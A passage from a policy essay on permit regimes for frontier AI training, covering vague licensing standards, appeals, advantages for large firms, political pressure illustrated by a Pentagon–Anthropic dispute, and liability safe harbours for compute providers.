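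Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI challenged the government in court over these restrictions, although Anthropic's legal case looked strong. A company that needs the same officials to approve its next model has good reason not to sue them. A permit law should therefore include protections that work even when no developer complains, such as publishing the reasons for every refusal.

### Vague standards and favouritism

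thezvi, who supports regulating frontier AI, worries about how the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would treat applicants. Officials would score each application, but the bill leaves most of the scoring rules for later and includes the applicant's reputation among the factors. A developer could satisfy every written rule and still not get a permit. The agency could refuse Elon Musk because officials disliked him, or shut out newcomers because nobody knew them. A developer might also spend heavily on a project without knowing what would get it approved.

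thezvi gives the main argument for discretion too. Companies can game a fixed checklist, and a regulator that could not consider whether a developer was acting in bad faith would have to impose stricter rules on everyone. The bill does limit the agency in other ways. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading lab in the previous three years. A randomly chosen panel of three would decide each application within 60 days, and the developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

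Published standards and written reasons would deal with much of the remaining problem. The regulator could replace "reputation" with a record of past violations, and presume that a developer meeting every published standard should get a permit. To refuse one anyway, it would have to identify the danger and the evidence for it. The published reasons could leave out trade secrets and security details.

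Written reasons would also help a developer prove that the regulator had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her bring a claim for unequal treatment. A developer could similarly compare its treatment with its competitors' if it could read the reasons the regulator gave them.

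Appeals need more care, because thezvi objects that they give a developer several chances to get a dangerous run approved. Suppose the panel and the appeal board each make the wrong decision 20% of the time, independently, and every refused developer appeals once. The chance that a dangerous run goes ahead rises from 20% to 36%, while the chance that a safe run stays blocked falls from 20% to 4%. If an official also appealed every approval, both risks would be 20%, because the board would decide every case. The bill gives a second official legal standing to contest decisions by the agency's head that are not cautious enough, which would make the system less one-sided.

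### An advantage for the largest companies

In Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licences would restrain law-abiding competitors while malicious developers ignored them. Catching those developers would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as training got cheaper, and would delay them by a few years at most. They argue that licensing would also leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. A security flaw in one model could then affect thousands of products, and those companies would decide which subjects people could discuss with AI. The companies would also gain influence over the regulator, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

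The falling cost of training is the strongest part of this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Even the slowest recent estimate for frontier AI is a fall of about 3-fold a year, so their point has become stronger since they wrote.

Their other example is a weaker objection to a permit rule. They estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 Nvidia A100 chips over 60 days. At 40% efficiency, those chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of a 10^25 threshold, so a developer training at that scale would not need a permit.

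Supporters of permits would reply that a few years may be enough to develop better safeguards, and that the cost of chips already keeps most companies out of frontier training. That is true, but a slow permit process would still hurt a start-up with a single project far more than a large company.

A firm deadline and a named official to take over late cases therefore protect small developers most. Publishing the standards that successful applicants met would also help newcomers, who cannot hire former regulators to explain what the office expects.

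Mark and Scher suggest using OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as templates for those standards, partly because this would help persuade a court that the rules target real risks. But new companies would then have to meet standards based on their largest competitors' policies. Smaller developers and independent researchers should be able to comment before the regulator adopts the standards.

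### Political pressure on developers

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government might use permits to pressure a developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February that it had three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

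Anthropic did not agree. The government then declared it a risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and acted arbitrarily. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which it completed after two of the three actions.

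In September, however, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Courts might therefore defer to a permit office that cited national security, even if the office had other motives. The office could also do harm less visibly than the Pentagon did, by not answering the company's next application.

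Supporters can reply that the government put this pressure on Anthropic without any permit law, and that a statute would at least set limits. Anthropic said after the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). This reply works well for releases, which the government already restricts informally, but less well for training, where a permit law would give officials a new power.

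The office should therefore be separate from the agencies that buy AI. Officials who negotiate government contracts should have no part in permit decisions, and the law should forbid the office from considering a developer's contract terms or public statements. The office could also keep a public log of every contact with the White House or the Pentagon about an application. These measures would not stop a determined president, but they would give a court more evidence than a four-page memorandum would.

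The court would also have to rule quickly. The California judgment came six months after the government's first action, and in that time 50,000 idle chips would cost a developer about $650 million. A permit law could require a special panel of judges to rule within 30 days and let them read secret evidence in private. The refusal should remain in force until they decide, because a ruling that upheld it could not undo training that had already taken place.

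### What the provider risks

If a provider refused the example order despite a valid permit, the developer could sue over a $432 million contract. If it supplied compute for a dangerous run that the regulator should never have approved, it might face a fine and claims from people the model later harmed. Unless the law specifies what the provider must do to avoid liability in both cases, its lawyers will advise it to refuse whenever they have doubts. Anthropic did something similar in June when it cut off all its customers because it could not identify the foreign ones in time.

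The solution is a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows set steps. Here, the provider would have to carry out the full token check and keep the records. American law already protects banks that report suspicious transactions from lawsuits by their customers. A permit law would need to protect providers when they refuse customers as well as when they report them. The table shows one way to do this.

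| What happens | Is the provider protected? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has no valid token, and the provider refuses | Yes | Developer |
| The register wrongly shows the permit as revoked, and the provider stops the run | Yes | Issuer |
| The developer got its permit by lying, and the provider supplies the chips | Yes, unless it knew | Developer |
| The permit is valid, but the provider refuses to honour its contract | No | Provider |
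| The provider supplies the chips without checking | No, even if a permit exists | Provider |

Congress would have to write a specific clause to make the issuer pay for a mistake in the register, because nobody can sue the US government for damages without Congress's consent. Congress could limit the payment to the rent on the chips left idle by the mistake. At $3.6 million a day, that would still give the issuer a strong reason to keep the register accurate.

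A provider might also suspect that a developer lied to get a valid permit. The provider should have to tell the issuer promptly but keep supplying the chips until the issuer replies. If it could stop the run on suspicion alone, it could use the rule to delay a rival's model. Where a provider owns part of the developer, the law should treat the provider as knowing anything its investment staff knew.

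The rental contract would have to fit these rules. It could make delivery conditional on a valid entry in the register and specify who pays for reserved chips while the developer waits. Without these terms, a provider that obeyed the permit law might still end up in court over unpaid rent.
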